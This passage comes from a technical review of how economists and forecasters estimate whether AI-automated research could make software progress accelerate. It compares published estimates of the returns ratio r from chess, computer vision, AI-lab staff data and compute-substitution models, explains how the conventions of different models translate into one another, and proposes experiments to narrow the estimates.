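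A developer can instead use the gain to train a better model, in which case m depends on how much more research the better model does. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which makes m equal to 1. They call this assumption "potentially questionable", and their main result depends heavily on it. The table keeps their exponents and their first doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency, and changes only m.

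| m | r in units of labor | Each doubling of training efficiency, relative to the last | Time until growth is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 124% | never |
| 1 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 2 | 2.77 | 29% | 6 months |

With these exponents, growth accelerates only if m is above 0.72.

### Capability

It is hard to put numbers on how good AI systems are at research, though that would be a more natural thing to measure. Ord points out that people disagree about which abilities to count, and that even if they agreed on a ranking of all AI systems, it would still be unclear what numbers to give them. In chess, for example, the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of one player beating another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and therefore exponentially in strength, and both descriptions are valid.

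A constant m cannot convert a scale like Elo into research labor. If labor were proportional to strength, every 100-point gain in rating would multiply labor by the same factor. A constant m would instead require every 10 percent gain in rating to multiply labor by the same factor, but a 10 percent gain means little because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary.

Some conclusions carry over from one scale to another. Ord finds that a singularity has the same date on a measure and on its logarithm, because when the measure becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. But growth that is faster than exponential on one scale need not be so on the other. A singularity on a narrow scale could also be a fairly ordinary event. If the average time between a system's mistakes on some tasks became infinite, for example, this would only mean that its success rate on those tasks had reached 100 percent.

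Eth and Davidson avoid the problem by defining the unit by its effect on research. They count an improvement in capability as one doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. This makes m equal to 1 by definition, but nobody can read such a quantity off a benchmark. They admit that the unit is less clear before AI can do all the research, and all the data for estimating r come from that period.

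### How much a doubling of training efficiency is worth

Davidson and Houlden use the same definition. To apply it to data on training efficiency, they need a value for m, which they put at about 2 by adding two effects.

Suppose a lab's training methods become twice as efficient and it spends as much computing power on training as before. Its next model is as good as one that the old methods would have produced with twice the computing power. For each unit of computing power spent on running it, a model trained on twice as much does more useful work. Call this gain N doublings. By the Chinchilla rule, the old methods would also have made the better model √2 times as large, and √2 times as expensive to run. The new methods avoid the extra expense, which is worth another half a doubling. So

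m = N + 0.5

Davidson and Houlden estimate m at about 1.7 from small-scale machine learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. They give the experiments more weight and settle on 2. The corresponding values of N are 1.2 and 2. If N is 1.2, ten times the training computation is worth a 16-fold gain in running efficiency, and if N is 2, it is worth a 100-fold gain.

Both kinds of evidence are indirect. For example, experiments by Andy Jones (2021; not the economist) found that a program playing the board game Hex could make up for less training with more computation during play, and the reverse. But a Hex program can turn extra computation directly into better moves by looking further ahead, and the rules settle who has won, while research offers neither advantage as reliably.

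Human productivity studies can suggest what a better worker is worth, but not how much better a model becomes when its training improves. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries to estimate that improvement. (Effective compute is the computing power it would take to train an equally good model without the new methods.) On exams written for people, GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Results from the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggest a gain of two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and a comparison of human brain size with IQ suggests two to six.

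Redwood Research also suggests that a tenfold increase in effective compute might yield three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and 20 times higher in the ranking of human professionals, such as 10th best in a field instead of 200th. The copies and the speed together multiply labor by 3.75, which corresponds to an m of only 0.57. An m of 2 requires a hundredfold increase in labor, so the better ranking would have to multiply labor by about another 27. Redwood Research thinks the best AI researchers achieve far more than typical ones, but it calls its numbers speculative and does not estimate this factor.

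The exact value of m can determine whether r exceeds the threshold of 1. Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 already includes the doubling (an m of 2). Their other adjustments are all multiplicative, so an m of 1 would reduce r to 0.6, and r reaches the threshold when m is 1.67. The small-scale experiments alone give an m of 1.7, which would put r almost exactly on the threshold.

As a check, Davidson and Houlden estimate r without counting better models, and get a value between 1 and 2. They describe this as broadly consistent with their median of 1.2. However, the check leaves out the downward adjustments that lower their main estimate from 4 to 1.2. With the same adjustments, it would give 0.3 to 0.6. The case for r > 1 in their model therefore depends on better models being worth much more than cheaper ones.

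### Whether one number can describe software

Every such conversion assumes that some number of copies of a weaker system can do the work of a better one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Chan and colleagues likewise doubt that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius.

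If extra copies of an AI system can't fully substitute for a more capable one, r could rise or fall. Chan and colleagues infer that capability gains may add more to research labor than their proportional assumption allows, which would raise r. But extra copies would contribute less than the model implies, which would lower it. If the remaining problems need a researcher like Radford, another million students contribute nothing, and efficiency gains stop speeding up research. Tadepalli therefore models efficiency and capability separately, and requires each to improve fast enough.

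A single measure of software can still work despite the example of the students, because it doesn't require comparing them with Radford directly. Successive AI models may differ only a little, so one can reasonably ask how many more copies of this month's model would make up for not having next month's. Chaining such comparisons gives a measure of software over a long period, much as statisticians chain yearly price indexes. Whether growth is accelerating now depends only on the present value of m, but how long it keeps accelerating depends on whether m stays high, which small comparisons made today cannot show. Even Tadepalli's model treats quality and cost as interchangeable within each task, though Tadepalli considers this more plausible than assuming they are interchangeable for research as a whole.

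Another defense is Ord's point that an efficiency-based model gives something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also make themselves smarter. Eth and Davidson note that developers could use better training methods to make an existing model cheaper (as with GPT-3.5 Turbo) or to make a more capable one (as with GPT-4), and that developers are generally more excited by the second option. This is some evidence that more capable models are more valuable than cheaper ones, though developers also have to please customers, while m concerns only research.

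A lower bound is useful mainly when it is above the threshold. If r were 1.2 in units of inference efficiency, more copies alone would be enough for acceleration. An r of 0.8 would leave open whether smarter systems could make up the difference. The bound holds only if systems of fixed ability can do all the research that later progress requires. If some discovery is beyond any number of them, growth could fall below the bound.

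## Calculating r from data on AI software

Estimating r requires records of how good some software was at different dates and how much research went into it. The simplest calculation then has four steps.

1. Choose an output series, such as the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test. If the series does not measure research labor, multiply the final result by the conversion exponent m.
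2. Choose an input series, such as the number of researchers in the field.
3. Plot the logarithm of each series against time. Steady growth appears as a straight line. The input line should already be straight well before the output data begin, because a recent hiring surge distorts the result.
4. Divide the slope of the output line by the slope of the input line.

For example, Erdil and colleagues use data in which the training efficiency of image classifiers doubled every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. Their figures imply that the number of authors in the field doubled about every 13 months. The growth rates are 0.92 and 0.64 log points a year, so their ratio, r, is about 1.4, which is also the result of dividing 13 by 9.

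### Why steady growth reveals only the ratio

The image data fit λ = 1 with β = 0.69, but they fit any other pair with the same ratio equally well, such as λ = 0.5 with β = 0.345, once θ is adjusted to match. When authors and efficiency both grow steadily, each level of efficiency occurs with only one number of authors. The data therefore don't show what twice as many people would have achieved with the same software, which would reveal λ, or what the same people would have achieved with better software, which would reveal β.

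A lab with an irregular history is more informative. Suppose a lab quadruples its staff within a month, and the growth rate of its software rises from 10 to 20 percent a year. The software has barely changed in that month, so the extra staff must have doubled the growth rate, which makes λ 0.5 (4^0.5 = 2). The lab then keeps its staff constant until the software has doubled, by which time growth has fallen from 20 to 15 percent. So β is log₂(20/15), or 0.415, and r = λ/β is 1.2.

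Real series mix the two kinds of change and add noise, so analysts fit both exponents at once. The logarithmic form of the law of motion suits ordinary linear regression:

ln g_A = ln θ + λ·ln E − β·ln A

Estimating three unknowns requires growth rates for at least three periods, and therefore measurements of A at four or more dates. More data are needed if the measurements are noisy or the two series are correlated. If ln A and ln E have a correlation of ρ, then n observations are only about as informative for estimating λ and β separately as n(1 − ρ²) observations of uncorrelated series. In the US productivity data of Bloom and colleagues, ρ is 0.974, so 67 yearly observations are equivalent to about three. The correlation does not reduce the precision of the ratio λ/β in this way.

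Regression also fails if the technology ever stops improving or gets worse, because the logarithm of a zero or negative growth rate is undefined. Erdil and colleagues therefore prefer to add random noise to the law of motion and search for the exponents that make the observed path most likely.

### Chess

Few kinds of software have a record good enough for such a fit. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, is the main exception. Its developers publish its Elo rating after each round of improvements, and Erdil and colleagues had 255 usable data points from 2013 to 2024. They converted rating gains into efficiency gains using the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, so about 99 Elo points equal one doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

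The best fit has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. Doubling the number of tests thus speeds up progress by 31 percent, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by 28 percent. The ratio is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. (Simply dividing the growth rates gives 2.4, as mentioned earlier.)

Unlike the US productivity data, the chess data give some evidence that research input matters. If it had no effect, including it in the model would improve the fit this much by chance about 0.4 percent of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the record and tested it on the rest. The later data were about 16 times as likely under the version with tests as an input as under the version without, which they call only a slight advantage. They chose the 80 percent split so that the first part would include a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish began using a neural network to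 evaluate positions.

The estimate is only 1.2 standard errors below the threshold of 1. Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence against "foom", but gives it more weight than its estimates for other software because the data are better. The units are also convenient, since efficiency here refers to running the program.

The number of tests is a less suitable measure of the input. Each test takes computing power as well as somebody's idea, so 0.83 is not the return to labor alone. Developers may also run more tests when the program seems ripe for improvement. Part of the correlation between tests and progress would then arise because expected progress leads to more testing. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this, and the resulting error could make the estimate of λ too high or too low.

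### Fields with a single growth rate

For most software, the only output data are an average growth rate over several years. Erdil and colleagues studied four such fields, using the number of different authors who published on each subject as the input. Two of the fields, SAT solvers and linear programming, are older than modern AI. SAT solvers determine whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints.

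| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Period | r from dividing growth rates | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

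The medians come from Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution for the unknowns and updates it on the data. Erdil and colleagues started with very vague distributions for λ and β, each with a median of 1, which implied a 90 percent interval for r from 0.03 to 37.5. Updating on a single growth rate greatly narrows this interval, but mostly by pulling the estimate toward the simple ratio.

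The interval is entirely above 1 only for SAT solvers, where the output figure is the least direct. Erdil and colleagues inferred that figure from another paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and assumed that hardware doubles every two years. For reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error, output is measured by how few trials the system needs. Neither this efficiency nor the training efficiency of image classifiers is research labor, so a threshold of 1 does not strictly apply to either.

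Ho and Whitfill applied the same method in 2025, with the number of published papers as the input, and added language models. Tadepalli lists their estimates as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). Chan and colleagues give the central estimates for these two fields and the third, reinforcement learning, as between 1.2 and 1.9. Since the figure for vision rounds to 1.3, the one for reinforcement learning is presumably about 1.2.

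The method constrains the separate exponents much less than their ratio. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90 percent interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0. Ho and Whitfill concede that exponents above 1 for research input are unrealistic and that the data are too limited to estimate the exponents individually, but they hope the ratio is still sound. But Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months until progress is ten times faster depends on the difference between the averaged exponents, which a single growth rate cannot determine.

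### Staff at AI companies

Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate uses more recent data and needs no fitting. It divides the growth rate of AI efficiency, 0.92 log points a year, by the growth rate of staff numbers at leading AI companies, 0.86. The resulting r is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The staff figure combines two similar estimates of annual headcount growth since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, 0.85 log points at OpenAI and about 0.88 across AI labs. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. The table shows the value of r that each of the four would give on its own.

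| Measure of efficiency | Growth, log points a year | Weight | r on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, minus hardware gains | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train a language model to fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Part of training gains that does not depend on the scale of training | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Computing power to train an image classifier to fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |

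Tadepalli gives the most weight to the estimate from running costs, the closest measure of research labor. But that estimate relies on a small set of models from April 2024 to November 2025, so Tadepalli adds the training estimates, which cover about a decade.

The value of r depends on both which estimates are included and how they are averaged. Dropping the estimate of 0.09 and scaling up the other weights would give an r of 1.26. Taking a weighted geometric mean of all four rates would instead give an efficiency growth rate of 0.71 and an r of 0.83, so the choice of average alone can move r across the threshold.

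In Tadepalli's simulations, this r exceeds 1 in 56 percent of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading the simulated shares as probabilities and notes that the numerator and denominator cover different years. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would reduce uncertainty about whether the model predicts an explosion more than learning all its other inputs together.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start with the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjust it for ways in which a closed loop would differ from the historical record. Their median of 1.2 is close to 1.4 only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel.

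| Adjustment | Factor | r afterward | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | 1.4 | One growth rate and a count of authors |
| More capable models | × 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Improvements after initial training | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgment |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgment |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measurements of progress in image classification |
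| Returns get worse as software improves | × 0.7 | 1.2 | Judgment, with a measured trend |

The doubling for more capable models converts training efficiency into research labor and rests on indirect evidence. The next factor, 1.45, allows for work on a model after its initial training, such as further training on selected examples, better prompts and programs that help the model use tools. OpenAI used such techniques to develop o1, an early reasoning model. Davidson and Houlden think these gains could be large but may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. They offer no measurement to support the 1.45.

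The reduction from 4 to 3 accounts for the yearly growth in experiments as companies bought more chips, since that growth would stop on fixed hardware. The reduction from 3 to 1.7 accounts for larger models also making new discoveries possible. Some algorithms may work only on large models, so each increase in scale may have given researchers more easy discoveries.

To estimate this second effect, Davidson and Houlden compare two doubling times for image classification. The 9-month figure comes from models of many sizes, while OpenAI's 16-month figure tracks the compute needed to match a fixed, fairly low level of performance. Dividing 9 by 16 gives the factor. They acknowledge that the hardware needed for that level of performance shrank over time, so this is not quite a test of fixed hardware, and progress on truly fixed hardware might be slightly faster. The comparison also changes the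 numerator of r but keeps the same author count, even though OpenAI studied a different span of years.

For the final step, Davidson and Houlden apply a ceiling on software. They guess, without data, that it is about ten tenfold improvements away, so r falls by 0.17 with each one. Based on data about the pace of improvement, they allow for three by 2030, which lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2.

Every step multiplies the previous value by a fixed factor, so the same steps can be applied to other starting estimates. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.26 for computer vision would give 1.1, and their estimate of 1.89 for language models would give 1.6. The chess estimate would give 0.7, or about 0.36 without the doubling, which chess does not need because its units already measure running efficiency. Davidson and Houlden consider the computer vision data the best available, whereas Epoch AI ranks the chess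 data first.

They express their uncertainty about r as a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a third of the median to three times the median, with probability spread evenly on a log scale. This gives about a 58 percent chance that r is above 1, though the width of the range is also a judgment.

### Growth in computing power

The reduction from 4 to 3 may be far too small. AI companies expanded their computing power even faster than their staff, which let them run more experiments. An estimate that compares software progress with staff growth alone attributes all the gains from those additional experiments to the staff.

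Ho and Whitfill provide the numbers for a correction. At OpenAI after November 2022, they put growth at 0.85 log points a year for staff and 1.3 for computing power, while the training efficiency of language models grew by about 1.1. As in the chip example, suppose research effort equals labor^α × computing power^(1−α), so that r for labor alone is α times λ/β. With λ/β calculated from the weighted average growth of both inputs, this gives:

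r = α·g_A / (α·g_L + (1−α)·g_K)

Here g_L and g_K are the growth rates of labor and computing power. The table applies the formula to Ho and Whitfill's growth rates. The last column uses Davidson and Houlden's conversion exponent of 2.

| Weight of labor, α | λ/β for both inputs together | r for labor on fixed hardware | The same with m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 2.59 |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 1.87 |
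| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| 1/3 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Ho and Whitfill favor the bottom row. In a competitive market, an input's weight should equal its share of spending. They start from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, which gives computing a 59 percent share. Counting only research staff, and including their stock and a broader set of research costs, raises that share to about 75 percent. They use the midpoint, about two-thirds. If papers measure both inputs together, then by the same reasoning their publication-based estimates should be divided by three, which gives 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for computer vision.

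On these growth rates, r reaches 1 only if labor has a weight of at least 84 percent with m = 1, or at least 49 percent with m = 2. The two uncertain conversions affect r in opposite directions, and neither has been firmly measured.

Davidson and Houlden argue for a mild correction because the most informative experiments are about as large as the training runs for the best current models. Those runs have grown along with computing budgets, so companies can't run many more such experiments than before. If only these experiments matter, the number of useful experiments has stayed roughly constant, g_K in the formula is zero, and r is 1.29 whatever the value of α. With α = 0.5, Davidson and Houlden's factor of 0.75 corresponds to useful experiments growing a third as fast as staff. By comparison, OpenAI's total computing power grew about one and a half times as fast as its staff.

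But if the useful experiments are that large, extra researchers may have little to do on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) tested whether labor can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is high if one input can easily replace the other and zero if research needs both in fixed proportions. The formula above assumes it is 1. Tadepalli reports that their estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research computing, and statistically indistinguishable from zero when they counted experiments at the scale of the best current models.

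If the elasticity is zero, a shortage of experiments would stop the loop from accelerating even if λ/β were well above 1, whereas at 2.58 AI labor could largely replace the missing experiments. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear which case is closer to the truth, because researchers may learn little about large models from small experiments, yet they can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

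Growing hardware can also inflate the output series. The 0.09 rate in Tadepalli's average comes from a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale produced a factor of about 2,700, leaving only 2.6 for everything else. The 0.09 is probably too pessimistic, because a closed loop would start from today's large scale and researchers could still look for algorithms that work well there. But they would lose the part of past progress that came from moving to ever larger scales, and the other three rates in the average do not separate out that part.

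### Errors in counting research and progress

Publication counts are a poor measure of research input. They leave out people who train models but do not publish, and if companies now publish less, research input has grown faster than the count and the true r is lower. The count also depends on how the field is defined. Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose papers combined computer vision with deep learning, which was rare in 2012, and their figures imply an almost 600-fold rise in authors over ten years. A count of everyone in computer vision would probably have grown more slowly and given a higher r.

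Staff counts at AI companies have the opposite weakness of ignoring research done elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a feature of most language models that owes much to work in computer vision. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would raise r. The effect could be large. Tadepalli cites growth of only 23 percent a year for research and engineering staff across the whole sector, and using that figure in place of 0.86 log points would raise r from 1.07 to about 4.4. But outside ideas may contribute less than their number suggests, because many may not work at the scale of the largest models.

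Data on training efficiency leave out gains from work done after initial training, which lowers estimates of r. Davidson and Houlden try to correct for this with a factor of 1.45. Ho and Whitfill suspect that reasoning models sped up software progress, which would also undermine their assumption that progress has been steady.

A newer problem is that people no longer do all the research. Tadepalli's calculation depends on AI having supplied only a small share of research labor during the years it covers. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. An estimate that covers this period but counts only people would understate the growth of research effort and so overstate r.

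Most of the published intervals for r do not allow for these errors. Erdil and colleagues and Ho and Whitfill calculate theirs as if the chosen input series were correct. Tadepalli varies the growth of research input, with an upper value of 1.15 that includes computing power for experiments, but does not multiply the result by labor's weight, which would be necessary if hardware were fixed.

### Experiments that could improve the estimates

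Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical analysis of the same data will not help much, and propose experiments instead. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Companies buy more chips and hire more people at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate, and random assignment would remove this problem. The experiment would also directly measure λ·(1−α), the exponent on computing power.

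Current estimates of the exponent on computing power are mostly guesses. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers thought that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their progress by 40 percent, which implies an exponent of 0.22. Davidson and Houlden's own median values, λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, give an exponent of 0.3, or a slowdown of 50 percent.

Another experiment would test whether algorithms found in small training runs still help in large ones. If they usually do, a fixed stock of hardware can support many useful experiments, and the correction for computing power matters less for the loop's future. Ho and Whitfill also want controlled comparisons of algorithms and training data. If better data explain most past progress, they would consider an explosion less likely, though AI systems might produce better data too. All such experiments are difficult to run at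 the largest scale because they require as much computing power as the largest training runs, which few organizations can afford.

A public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, already provides some of the data these experiments would collect. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that the contest has a long public record and resembles real research on training. Because the hardware for the final run never changes, bigger clusters cannot inflate the measured progress. In July, METR (2026) estimated very roughly that each further 1 percent improvement costs $2,500 in human labor.

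That price alone does not give r, because r compares proportional changes. If λ = 1 and contestants had already put in labor worth $250,000, r would be 1, since $2,500 is 1 percent of that total. With $500,000 of past labor, r would be 2. The total should also include the outside research that contestants borrowed from, which nobody has priced. The speedrun measures training speed for a small model, so its r would still need converting into research labor, and the same methods may not help large models.

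Companies hold the missing data on the largest models. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs publish what they spend on running AI in different areas over time. Data on how companies divide spending would improve estimates of α, and data on spending to run AI researchers would help measure the research effort that staff counts now miss.

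## Translating the condition between published models

### A ratio, a sum and an exponent

Most models with a single feedback loop use the condition λ > β, which appears in three forms. Erdil and colleagues and Epoch AI write it as a ratio, λ/β > 1. Whitfill and Wu write it as a sum, φ + λ > 1. Ord writes the closed loop as dA/dt = k·A^(1+λ−β), where growth accelerates if the exponent on A is above 1.

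Because φ = 1 − β, the sum and the exponent are the same number. The ratio is a different number, but it crosses 1 at the same point. The ratio and the exponent can be confused because Ord calls the exponent r, a symbol also used for the ratio.

| Source of the exponents | Exponent on labor | β | Ratio | Sum or exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden's medians | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
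| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| US economy (Bloom and colleagues) | 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | −1.1 |

Putting the 1.20 from the top row into Ord's equation as r makes each doubling of software take 87 percent as long as the one before, instead of the correct 97 percent. If the first doubling takes a month, software then diverges after about 8 months instead of 29.

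The exponent equals 1 + β(r − 1), where r is the ratio, so the two are equal whenever β is 1. Chan and colleagues' β is 1.01, so a reader checking their exponents would not notice if the two had been confused.

Getting from the ratio to the exponent requires one more parameter. In terms of λ, the exponent is

1 + λ·(1 − 1/r)

For positive β, Ord's parameter is always below 1 + λ, however large r is. Davidson and Houlden's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. If λ, the exponent on labor, is 0.3, this converts to only 0.55 to 1.22 in Ord's terms. Using 3.6 in Ord's equation without converting it would make each doubling take 16 percent as long as the last, whereas the converted value of 1.22 gives 86 percent.

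Below the threshold, the exponent determines the form of growth, but the ratio alone does not. Growth is quadratic when the exponent is 0.5 and linear when it is 0. A ratio of 0.5 is consistent with both, since λ = 0.5 with β = 1 gives quadratic growth and λ = 1 with β = 2 gives linear growth.

### Adding computing power for experiments

Davidson and Houlden give research two inputs, labor L and computing power for experiments K. In the notation used here, their model is

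dA/dt = θ·E^λ·A^(1−β), with E = L^α·K^(1−α) and L = c·A

The labor exponent α is the percentage rise in research effort from one percent more labor. K stays fixed, so we can treat it as part of the constant, and the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λα−β).

Doubling research labor raises research effort only by a factor of 2^α, because the computing power for experiments has not changed. λα therefore replaces λ in the earlier rule for doubling times, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before.

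Davidson and Houlden then define p = λα and r = λα/β, which turns the factor into

2^(p(1/r − 1))

Their medians of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give p = 0.3 and r = 1.2. Epoch AI's formula, λ/β, would give 2.4 for the same exponents because it leaves out α. An r of 2.4 from Epoch AI's model and an r of 1.2 from theirs can therefore describe the same research process. One has to multiply Epoch AI's r by α before comparing the two.

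Davidson and Houlden draw p and r independently in their simulations. They acknowledge that λα and β are more basic, but they draw r directly because the evidence is about r. If the data imply that r is 2 and a simulation draws a high λα, then β must also be high to match the data. Their reasoning seems right, since steady growth reveals only the ratio of λα to β. But the speed of an explosion then depends on p, for which there is little evidence. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 98 percent as long as the last if p is 0.15, the bottom of their range, and 93 percent as long if p is 0.6, the top.

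### Why r falls toward a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls in equal steps as software improves, reaching zero at a ceiling. They assume a ceiling because no program could make a basic calculator perform like a top expert. They also note that most fields have steeper diminishing returns than software, so software may come to resemble them.

The model keeps p fixed, so a lower r means a higher β. In the model, improvements therefore get harder to find at an increasing rate as software approaches the ceiling, so β rises rather than staying constant as it does in the idea production function.

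| Share of doublings used up | r | β | Each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 97% |
| 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 115% |
| 9/10 | 0.12 | 2.5 | 460% |
| All | 0 | infinite | – |

Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling by comparing AI with the human brain. They assume that training an AI system able to replace AI researchers takes about 10^28 operations, against roughly 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, AI's learning efficiency would have to improve by two to six orders of magnitude to match people's. They estimate another four to ten orders of magnitude from ways to do better than people, such as more data, better teaching material and learning algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints.

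They count each tenfold improvement as a year of recent progress, and each year as four doublings, so the ceiling is 24 to 64 doublings away. If it is 44 doublings away, the middle of that range, r drops below 1 after about seven doublings. They say that a straight-line decline is a very specific assumption and could be too aggressive or too conservative. Their 1.2 is a starting value, so using it in a model with a constant β gives a much larger explosion than theirs.

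### How easily labor can replace computing power

The formula E = L^α·K^(1−α) assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power, σ, is 1. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a cost-minimizing lab will use σ percent more computing power per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu allow σ to take any positive value by using the standard function with a constant elasticity of substitution, often abbreviated CES:

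E = (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here γ is the weight of computing power, so 1 − γ corresponds to Davidson and Houlden's α. Some authors report ρ instead of σ. The conversion is σ = 1/(1−ρ), so a negative ρ means that σ is below 1.

The table shows how research effort changes when labor grows and computing power stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| Research labor | Effort, σ = 0.5 | Effort, σ = 1 | Effort, σ = 2 |
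|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

Whitfill and Wu derive a different condition for each column.

**When σ is below 1**, effort can never exceed a fixed limit, which is 2 in the table. Once labor is abundant, adding more has no effect, and progress follows the same law as with a constant staff. Growth then accelerates without limit only if φ > 1 (equivalently, β < 0). Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

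When σ equals 1, the condition is φ + (1−γ)λ > 1. Substituting φ = 1 − β and 1 − γ = α gives λα > β, which is Davidson and Houlden's condition r > 1.

**When σ is above 1**, labor eventually accounts for nearly all of the effort, so effort grows in proportion to labor. The condition is then φ + λ > 1, or equivalently λ > β, and no longer depends on the weights.

With Davidson and Houlden's medians, a σ above 1 would double the ratio from 1.2 to 2.4. Because β is positive, a σ below 1 would rule out a lasting explosion.

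Over any realistic stretch of progress, it makes little difference whether σ is 0.99 or 1.01, because the three conditions describe what happens when labor has grown without limit. At any moment, growth is accelerating if λ times labor's current share is above β, where the share is the percentage rise in effort from one percent more labor. As labor grows, the share stays at α if σ is 1, falls toward zero if σ is lower, and rises toward 1 if σ is higher.

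With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, growth accelerates as long as the share is above 0.42. If the share starts at 0.5 and σ is 0.5, it falls below 0.42 once research labor has grown by 40 percent, so the acceleration ends almost immediately. If σ is 0.9, the share doesn't fall below 0.42 until research labor has grown 21-fold. If σ is above 1 but the share starts at a third, growth slows at first and speeds up later.

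The two estimates of σ mentioned earlier, 2.58 and roughly zero, fall on opposite sides of 1, and neither is reliable. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. When they use only data from 2020 onward, the higher estimate drops to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with a σ of 1 or less. The lower estimate is actually −0.10, although σ cannot be negative in theory, and it falls to −0.77 in the later data.

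### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

All three conditions assume that software progress doesn't let a lab run more experiments. One objection is that if a training method becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips. On this view, doubling software efficiency doubles both inputs to the CES function, which doubles effort whatever the value of σ. Effort is again proportional to A, so the condition becomes λ > β in all three cases, and a σ below 1 no longer prevents an explosion.

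Software progress may increase the number of experiments the hardware can support more slowly than it increases AI labor. Suppose that number grows as A^q, with q below 1. If σ is 1, the condition is λ(α + (1−α)q) > β, which lies between the two versions above. If σ is below 1, the slower-growing input limits progress, and the condition is λq > β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, q has to exceed 0.42, so each doubling of A would have to increase the number of experiments by at least a third.

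Accepting this reply also changes the evidence on σ. If better software has been making experiments cheaper, then the price of research computing has fallen faster than hardware prices have. When Whitfill and Wu adjust computing prices as a check, their higher estimate of σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10). They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this estimate moves from above 1 to below it. Still, the value of σ matters much less if both inputs grow with software.

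Whitfill and Wu's second model contains the counter-reply. It assumes that researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the largest current training runs, so the relevant input is

number of experiments = x · (research computing power / training computing power)

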